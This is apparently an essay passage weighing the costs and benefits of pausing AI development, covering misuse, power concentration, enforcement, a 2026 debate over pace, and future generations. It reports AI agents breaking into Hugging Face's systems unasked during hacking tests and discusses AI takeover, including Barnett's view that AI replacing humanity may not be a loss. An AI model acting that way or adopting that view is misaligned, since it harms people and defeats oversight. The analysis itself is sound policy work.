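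Even a small risk of a permanent ban can cancel the gain from waiting. In the earlier example with a 50% misalignment risk that falls 5% a year, average remaining life is 700 years if AI launches now and 774 years if it launches after the best wait of 8.8 years. Under a permanent ban, people would get only their ordinary 40 years, so a 10% chance of one would cancel the gain. For a pause meant to last one year, a chance of less than 3% would cancel it, because a shorter wait gains less.

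With actual death rates, waiting is worth more and could justify accepting a higher risk of a ban. Still, anyone designing a pause should decide in advance how it will end. Carlsmith wants standards that companies can realistically meet, partly because he thinks governments are more likely to adopt a slowdown that has a way to end.

### Time for defenders and attackers

A delay would most help the defences against engineered plagues that take longest to build, such as vaccine factories. It would also give software defenders time to repair known flaws before a stronger model found more.

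But existing models stay in use during a slowdown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the danger of operating a model, which builds up every month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, which comes with each gain in capability. If companies make the same gains over a longer period, the danger from advancing stays the same while the danger from operating models has more months to build up. The paper is about misalignment, but the same reasoning applies to misuse.

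Bostrom includes this longer exposure in his list and adds that more advanced AI might have reduced the danger. His reader asked why anyone should expect such AI to help more than it harms. It probably would do more good than harm against plagues, as long as the help arrived before somebody misused the same system.

Existing AI models would probably add fairly little danger during a delay. Combining the specialists' forecast of the added risk with the average death toll in the model of lone attackers gives about 84,000 extra expected deaths over a five-year delay, compared with about 310 million deaths from other causes. The far deadlier attacks that could take away much of general AI's benefit may need a system that doesn't exist yet.

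A delay is therefore likely to reduce the danger of catastrophic misuse if governments use it to build defences. But it can't keep an ability from attackers who already have it. Carlsmith mentions the spread of biological skills as a reason to pause earlier. By Anthropic's assessment, its best models may already help people make known weapons but can't yet replace the experts who could design new ones. A pause now might therefore come too late to stop AI from helping people make known weapons, but early enough to stop it from helping them design new ones.

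A pause would also have to cover more than the leading companies. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies paused, others could pass them in about a year and offer more capable systems with weaker safeguards.

### Time to agree on sharing

People can bargain for a share of the gains more easily while companies and governments still need their work, and a delay would give them longer to do so. Governments could set up public investment funds or agree to tax capital before the largest fortunes existed.

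Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argued that people have most reason to promise to share while nobody knows who will win. A delay could therefore make agreement easier if it let other companies catch up with the leaders, because the winners would be harder to predict. If it held every company in its current place, the winners would be easier to predict and agreement could become harder.

Amodei presents a coordinated slowdown as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". Preserving those advantages may be necessary to persuade companies to take part, but it would also protect the few that are ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race, and objects to letting the industry police itself. The AI Futures Project has proposed a slowdown that would spread power across more companies and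 countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That would do more to prevent a few from capturing the gains, though the leaders have less reason to accept it.

A slowdown could also allow work on narrower AI systems to continue, so some of the medical benefits could arrive during the wait. Carlsmith thinks these systems could provide many of the benefits, but he expects them to fall further short of general AI than their strongest advocates hope.

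Delay won't help spread the wealth from AI if governments don't act. The US Congress is still divided and inactive even on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and sharing wealth is much harder to agree on. Bostrom warns that a pause could also cause a recession and make people see politics as a fight over fixed resources, which would make them less generous. His reader replied that the world economy was doing well enough before such AI existed. Whether delay would stop a few people from capturing the gains is harder to predict than its effect on misuse, because it depends almost entirely on political choices.

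### The power to enforce a pause

A delay would give governments time to adopt the protections against AI-enabled coups that Forethought recommends. But someone would have to enforce the delay, and they could abuse that power.

Carlsmith thinks the problem is manageable within one country. Aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve systems without controlling them. Companies would confidentially show the regulator their evidence of safety and continue to compete.

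That arrangement fails between rival countries. To approve a new American system, an international inspector might need to see how it works, and the United States would expect China to learn any secrets the inspection revealed. The rivals could share all the secrets in a single joint project, or one country or alliance could become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Either solution would put the most powerful technology in the world under one authority.

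Enforcing a delay could also require intrusive surveillance. Bostrom warns that a strong control apparatus could move the world toward totalitarianism. One of his readers replied that governments control nuclear material and dangerous chemicals without global tyranny, and that large data centres are no harder to control. This is convincing as long as dangerous AI needs large data centres. As algorithms improve, inspectors would also have to watch researchers and small groups of chips. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to do that thoroughly much scarier than chip controls.

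In the example with an 8.8-year wait, people gain 74 years on average by waiting. If life under permanent authoritarian rule were worth nothing, the pause would cancel this gain by raising the chance of such rule after an aligned launch by a little under 10 percentage points. If life under that rule were half as good as now, the chance would have to rise by about 19 points. But if each year under it were as bad as ten years of present life are good, and people could not refuse life extension, a rise of less than one point would be enough.

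The figures from 80,000 Hours imply that the chance of such a regime is only about 1.25% to begin with, so an increase of 10 percentage points would be enormous. An increase of one point is much easier to imagine, and whether a pause is worth that added risk depends on how cruel the regime would be.

Carlsmith's two worries about power call for opposite remedies. A democratic alliance that imposes the slowdown alone can keep its lead over authoritarian states but may become too powerful. If all the major powers run the slowdown together, no single one dominates, but the authoritarian ones may catch up. Caplan considered a single totalitarian world government the worst case, which is a reason to prefer several powers to one. People who trust the leading democracy to stay democratic will find that reason weaker.

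Racing ahead can concentrate power too, in a company or a government. Carlsmith suggests protections for a slowdown, including expiry dates, openness about its decisions and oversight by several independent bodies. An expiry date would also help keep a pause from becoming permanent.

### War and secret projects

If every major power slowed down, none would have to fear that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead, removing one reason to start a preventive war. Carlsmith points out that even a government with no fear of misalignment might join the slowdown for this reason. The extra time would also let states develop ways to check one another's data centres.

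The agreement itself could cause a war, though. Bostrom warns that some states might cheat, or accuse others of cheating. The Soviet Union violated the treaty that bans biological weapons, which had no effective system of inspection, by running a huge secret weapons programme for years. A hidden team of AI researchers with a modest number of chips could be even harder to find.

Carlsmith expects that the threat of a cyberattack or a military strike may have to back up any agreement. States could build their approved data centres where a rival could easily destroy them if the agreement collapsed. These measures would make cheating less tempting, but a false accusation could then lead to an attack on another great power.

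Secrecy creates further dangers even if nobody attacks. Bostrom imagines a pause with an exemption for national security, which would move AI work from companies to the military. The work might then focus more on weapons and less on safety, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk of a coup.

Most of the risk of war during a delay would exist even without the delay. At roughly 1.3% a year, the chance of a great-power war over nine years is about 11%, and a delay adds to that only if general AI would have made war less likely in those years. Carlsmith wouldn't be surprised if the first years after safe superintelligence arrives were still very dangerous.

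A joint slowdown with good inspections would probably make war less likely, while a slowdown that one side imposed by force could make it more likely. A country that slowed down alone would threaten its rivals less, but it might be tempted to attack them if it fell behind.

### The 2026 argument over pace

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown, a position close to Carlsmith's. The AI Futures Project went much further that month and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

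On September 12, Amodei called for a slower pace for two reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in tests of their hacking ability, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet.

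He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models available then. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that Altman promised to admit such evaluators to OpenAI, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward".

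President Trump rejected the idea two days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown* reports that he argued the government already had enough power over AI companies and that more guardrails could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. His former AI adviser David Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if they were worried, and suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals.

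Trump's objection is strong against a long slowdown by the United States alone. It is weaker against a slowdown no longer than the American lead, and weaker still against one that China joins. It also depends on the winner being able to control what it builds. In Carlsmith's example, there is still a 50% chance that everyone dies after a country wins the race.

China's reaction was not encouraging either. Its foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Yet the two governments have made some progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

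In that second essay, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are very great, and that companies can build it safely.

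In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei's answer would separate his worry about China from his belief that the benefits are worth the risk. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence.

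Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because the leading companies are close together. But Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project estimates it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, and expects more from rules that make companies wait before they use a new model to build its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

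| Measure | Median delay | Deaths worldwide in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones one training run by six weeks | 2–3 days, to dangerous capabilities | 340,000–510,000 |
| A 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | About 4 weeks, to AI that can do nearly all office work | 4.8 million |
| A 60–90 day wait | 3.5–5 months, to AI that can do nearly all office work | 18–26 million |

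The estimates for the two waiting periods assume that companies keep to them until general AI arrives. The death figures are upper limits on the number of deaths each delay could cause.

By Carlsmith's rule of thumb, a delay of two to three days is worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers misalignment risk by about 0.005 percentage points, or one chance in 20,000. Six weeks of extra safety work could plausibly achieve that, although nobody could measure such a small change. But two or three days is far too short to build a vaccine factory, pass a law against coups or negotiate with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks failed.

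## Does the answer change if future generations count?

If only people now alive count, delay is harmful because many of them will die before general AI arrives. On the impersonal view, which also counts future generations, those deaths are a tiny part of what is at stake, and much longer delays can be worthwhile.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) estimates how many possible lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers powered by the stars could run simulated people, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

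Bostrom concludes that counting future generations favours reducing the risk of extinction over hurrying. A delay loses the first few years of a very long future, while extinction loses all of it. If civilisation could last a billion years, each worth the same, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total value. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it on average, as much as a delay of ten million years would lose.

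The conclusion holds under much more modest assumptions. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that a typical species lasts about a million years. If humanity lasted that long and never left Earth, a percentage point would still be worth 10,000 years of delay.

Longer lives also matter less on this view. If only total well-being counts, one life of 1,400 years is worth the same as 35 equally good lives of 40 years, one after another. Most of the benefit in Bostrom's 2026 model comes from existing people living longer, so most of it disappears if new people would otherwise take their place.

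A delay might even cause no loss. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) points out that this depends on what eventually ends humanity. If the end has a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, a year's delay removes a year from the end of history, when life may be at its best. But if progress itself leads to the end, perhaps through some future weapon, the delay postpones the end too. People then get an extra year at today's quality of life and lose nothing later.

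### The danger of waiting

On the impersonal view, delay is bad mainly because something else might destroy civilisation during the wait. Carlsmith roughly estimates that risk at 0.1% a year. That is a million times larger than what a year's delay would otherwise lose, which is a billionth of the future.

Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that weighs this risk against the risk of the launch. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as the year's other dangers would lower it. If the other dangers amount to h a year and misalignment risk falls at a continuous rate r, that happens when misalignment risk reaches

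h/(h + r)

If h is 0.1% and misalignment risk falls 5% a year, the answer is about 1.9%. The table shows the results of this rule for the earlier examples, assuming that a successful launch ends the other dangers.

| Starting misalignment risk | Discount | Best wait, counting people now alive | Best wait, counting the whole future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 8.8 years | 64 years |
| 50% | 50% | 9.4 years | 64 years |
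| 20% | 0% | None | 46 years |
| 20% | 50% | None | 46 years |

A fixed discount slightly shifted the earlier dates, but only because people live ordinary years during the wait. Those years are too few to matter in a future of a billion years, so the discount has no effect on the last column.

If the danger shrinks during the wait, counting future generations makes waiting worthwhile at a lower level of risk. Suppose the AI is certain to be aligned, but its launch carries some other risk of ending civilisation, and this risk falls 5% a year. When future generations count, waiting is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 1.9%. The threshold is about 12% when only people now alive count, at actual death rates.

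Waiting becomes less attractive if the world grows more dangerous in the meantime. At a background risk of 1% a year, the wait falls from 64 years to 22. Bostrom also cites work by Aschenbrenner suggesting that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build terrible weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could then make long-run survival more likely by shortening the dangerous period, even if it raised the risk at first.

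For the same reason, a delay can be too long. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends developing AI slowly enough to make existential risk negligible, for example below 0.001% a century. It argues that extinction could lose humanity the whole cosmos, in reply to people who say that each year of delay loses it a galaxy. But if 0.001% were the target for the launch itself, reducing the risk from 1.9% to that level would take another 147 years at the same rate of progress. Over that time, a background risk of 0.1% a year would add up to nearly 14%, far more than the risk that the extra safety work could remove.

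### Temporary and permanent losses

On this view, whether a disaster is permanent matters far more than how many people it kills. In the earlier example, war has a 5% chance of killing half of humanity. If the survivors rebuild within 1,000 years, the war destroys at most a millionth of a billion-year future. If they never rebuild, it destroys nearly all of that future, so the 5% risk reduces the expected value by almost 5%. This calculation gives almost no weight to four billion deaths, which makes it a poor guide to morality on its own, but it shows why recovery matters so much to future generations.

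Captured gains accounted for more than half of the total discount in that example. If the owners kept the benefits for 1,000 years and then shared them, the loss to the whole future would be tiny. The loss could be large if the first owners of general AI also claimed the resources of space and passed them on forever.

Permanent authoritarian rule would still rank among the most serious risks. If a regime made life only 30% as good as it could have been, and lasted permanently, a 10% chance of it would reduce the future's expected value by 7%. It would harm every later generation, so even a small chance of preventing it would be worth a great deal.

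### Survival and how good the future is

So far, the calculation has assumed that a future without a catastrophe is close to the best possible. MacAskill (2025) doubts this in *Introducing Better Futures*. He distinguishes surviving, which means avoiding extinction or permanent disempowerment, from flourishing, which is how good the future is if people survive.

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, its future will on average be 10% as good as the best it could achieve. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views. Removing all the risk to survival would raise the expected value of the future from 8% of the best possible to 10%. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it from 8% to 80%. The second gain is 36 times the first. Improving the average surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing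 all the risk to survival.

The 10% is a judgement about futures that nobody can picture well. MacAskill thinks a world like ours without its worst flaws might seem like utopia and still fall far short of what is possible. Someone who thought such a world was 80% as good as the best possible one would find the two gains equal. MacAskill also thinks improving the future is probably harder than protecting it, so he puts the two tasks only "in the same ballpark" of priority.

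With his figures, a pause could raise humanity's chance of survival and still lower the expected value of the future. If the chance of survival rose from 80% to 85%, but the pause concentrated so much power that the average future if humanity survives fell from 10% of the best possible to 9%, the expected value would fall from 8% of the best possible to 7.65%.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a similar example. In this example, governments could form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but permanently make the future 5% worse by reducing diversity and increasing control over citizens. The expected value is 99% of what a safe and free future would be worth without the world government, and 95% with it. Following Bostrom's rule of thumb, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would still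 mean forming the world government.

That rule works well if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. This might be true because any decent civilisation might gradually discover what is good and pursue it. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. Value might also have an upper limit that most good futures would nearly reach. But suffering doesn't seem to have such a limit, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Different groups might also divide up the resources of space, with some using them well and others badly, which could leave the future anywhere between the extremes.

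These replies are persuasive enough to make the rule unsafe to rely on for questions of power, but they don't show that anyone can reliably improve the future a million years from now. Preventing a dictatorship this century is a more promising aim than designing the ideal society, because people can recognise a dictatorship.

### When every problem has to be solved

Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, thinks making AI go well may require a pause of several decades. Besides alignment, he worries about concentrated power, the welfare of AI systems and their ability to manipulate people. If failing to solve any one of these problems would lose most of the future's value, solving only some of them does little good.

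Suppose there are four such problems, each with an independent 50% chance of being solved. The chance of solving all four is about 6%. Guaranteeing a solution to one raises that only to 12.5%. Once people have solved the other three, solving the last raises the chance from 50% to 100%.

Dai uses this to question the idea that the first part of a pause is the most valuable. In his example, the chance of solving one problem after x years is 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10), and the chance of solving all four is that chance raised to the fourth power.

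| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |
| 40 years | 97% | 88% |

With one problem, the first decade helps twice as much as the second, but with four, the second helps slightly more. Dai adds that during a long pause people might become more intelligent through human enhancement, or come to understand the problems well enough to choose a sensible policy.

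MacAskill disagreed with him in an online exchange. He thinks that extending a very rapid period of AI progress from six months to a year would do at least as much good as extending it from one decade to two, and would be much easier. He argues that most research has diminishing returns, and that even a short pause would keep people from being taken by surprise.

Dai's example is weaker support for a long pause than it first appears. Even with four problems, the first year of the pause adds nearly two percentage points to the chance of success, and the yearly gain peaks at about three points after ten years. The example also depends on each failure being ruinous. If each unsolved problem removed only a fifth of the future's value, the first decade would add 16 points to the expected value and the second only 9. His argument is strongest for problems like permanent dictatorship, where one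 failure could undo success on all the others.

### Barnett's case against delay

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species that utilitarians need not share. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but AIs that killed everyone could still build their own, perhaps across many galaxies. Utilitarians value well-being regardless of who has it, so if the AIs had good lives, much of the future's value would survive.

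Barnett compares this to the way each generation dies and another replaces it. He thinks AI killing everyone would be a disaster for the people who died, but might not be one for the rest of time. He accepts that a utilitarian could still argue for delay by claiming that AIs would not be conscious or would cause immense suffering. But he complains that people who favour delay seldom make that argument, and that many of them expect AIs to be conscious.

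Barnett's critics replied that the next generation of humans will share most of our values through genes and culture, while AIs may care about quite different things. Some also doubted that AIs would have feelings or preferences that matter morally. Barnett answered that future AIs will learn from human data, and that economic pressure will favour systems with complex preferences. He thinks an AI civilisation might turn out better or worse than ours.

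His argument works only if the AI civilisation would be worth nearly as much as the human one. If it were worth half as much, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point would save half a percent of the future's value, which would still justify a delay of five million years in the billion-year example. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, a one-year pause that lowered the risk of takeover by one point would be worthwhile unless the AI civilisation was worth at least about 90% as much as ours.

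Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a figure that high. If there were a 30% chance that the AIs felt nothing and a 70% chance that their lives were as good as ours, their civilisation would be worth 70% as much as ours on average. The average reaches 100% only if AIs might also have much better lives than people do. That is possible, and Barnett says his opponents give little evidence against it, but he gives little evidence for it.

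The argument also applies mainly to takeover by AI. It gives no reason to worry less about a war that destroys the data centres along with the people, or about a human dictator who controls aligned AI. If AIs can have good lives, they can presumably have bad ones, and a ruler might own far more of them than there are people. Counting their welfare could therefore make permanent authoritarian rule more alarming.

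Barnett also opposes delay because it would harm people who are alive now. He supposes that AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it. At about 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people, or 8.3% of the population, would die during the pause, while the risk would fall by one percentage point. Even if a two-year pause halved the risk, the percentage of people who died during it would be larger than the reduction in risk.

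The 680 million is an upper limit because it assumes that AI would have prevented all of those deaths. The other side of the comparison depends on the small starting risk. Barnett took the 2% figure from an old estimate by a critic, who had offered it as a cautious minimum and expected a pause to lower the risk by more than a percentage point a year. The critic agreed that a pause that achieved less would not be worthwhile if future people counted for nothing. Barnett accepts that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

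But he would reject the argument from future generations even if the risk were higher. He says that if 10²³ possible people each count for something, the billions now alive become a rounding error, which he calls a "ghastly moral stance". Many people who care about future generations would agree that the living shouldn't count for so little. They could give the future substantial weight without letting it outweigh everything else.

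### Bostrom's choice

Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a safer one when challenged. The bold claim is that humanity should accept large risks to get superintelligence soon. The safer claim is only that this follows if we count no one but existing people. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish that analysis now and postpone the one that includes future generations, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the second analysis is published.

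Bostrom planned to include the impersonal view but left it out because the paper was already long, and he admits that the analysis "might never get done". He says he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He thinks its implications are still worth working out, because it might be part of a better and more complicated view, or have some of the votes in a "moral parliament" of ethical theories.

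This is a good reason to do the analysis, and most of Bostrom's earlier work took the impersonal view. How he presents the results is more open to dispute. He states in the abstract that he takes a person-affecting stance, but one reader complained that he often presents his conclusions as if they held on any view, as in the comparison with risky surgery. The same reader objected that, by Bostrom's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled the whole human future on a slim chance of immortality. Under the simple model, they could indeed have accepted a 96% risk of ending human history if the other 4% brought 1,400 years of life.

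Bostrom's interest in existing people departs less from his earlier work than Häggström suggests. "Astronomical Waste" ends by arguing that anyone who cares mainly about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, because those people have to survive until the benefits arrive.

Bostrom and his readers also disagreed about how much the public cares about later generations. Some readers pointed to rules on nuclear waste and climate change that cover decades or centuries. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens. Barnett cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. The survey is some evidence that most people don't think as Bostrom did in 2003, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to the future.

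Whether future generations count matters less for the next few years than one might expect from the debate. If misalignment risk starts at 20% and falls 5% a year, the best wait for people now alive is about 11 years in Bostrom's model with Carlsmith's death rate of 0.75%. Counting the whole future, it is 46 years. Waiting is therefore better on both views for the first decade, which is longer than most proposed slowdowns. The two views disagree from the start only if safety research is slow, lowering the risk by about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points a year.
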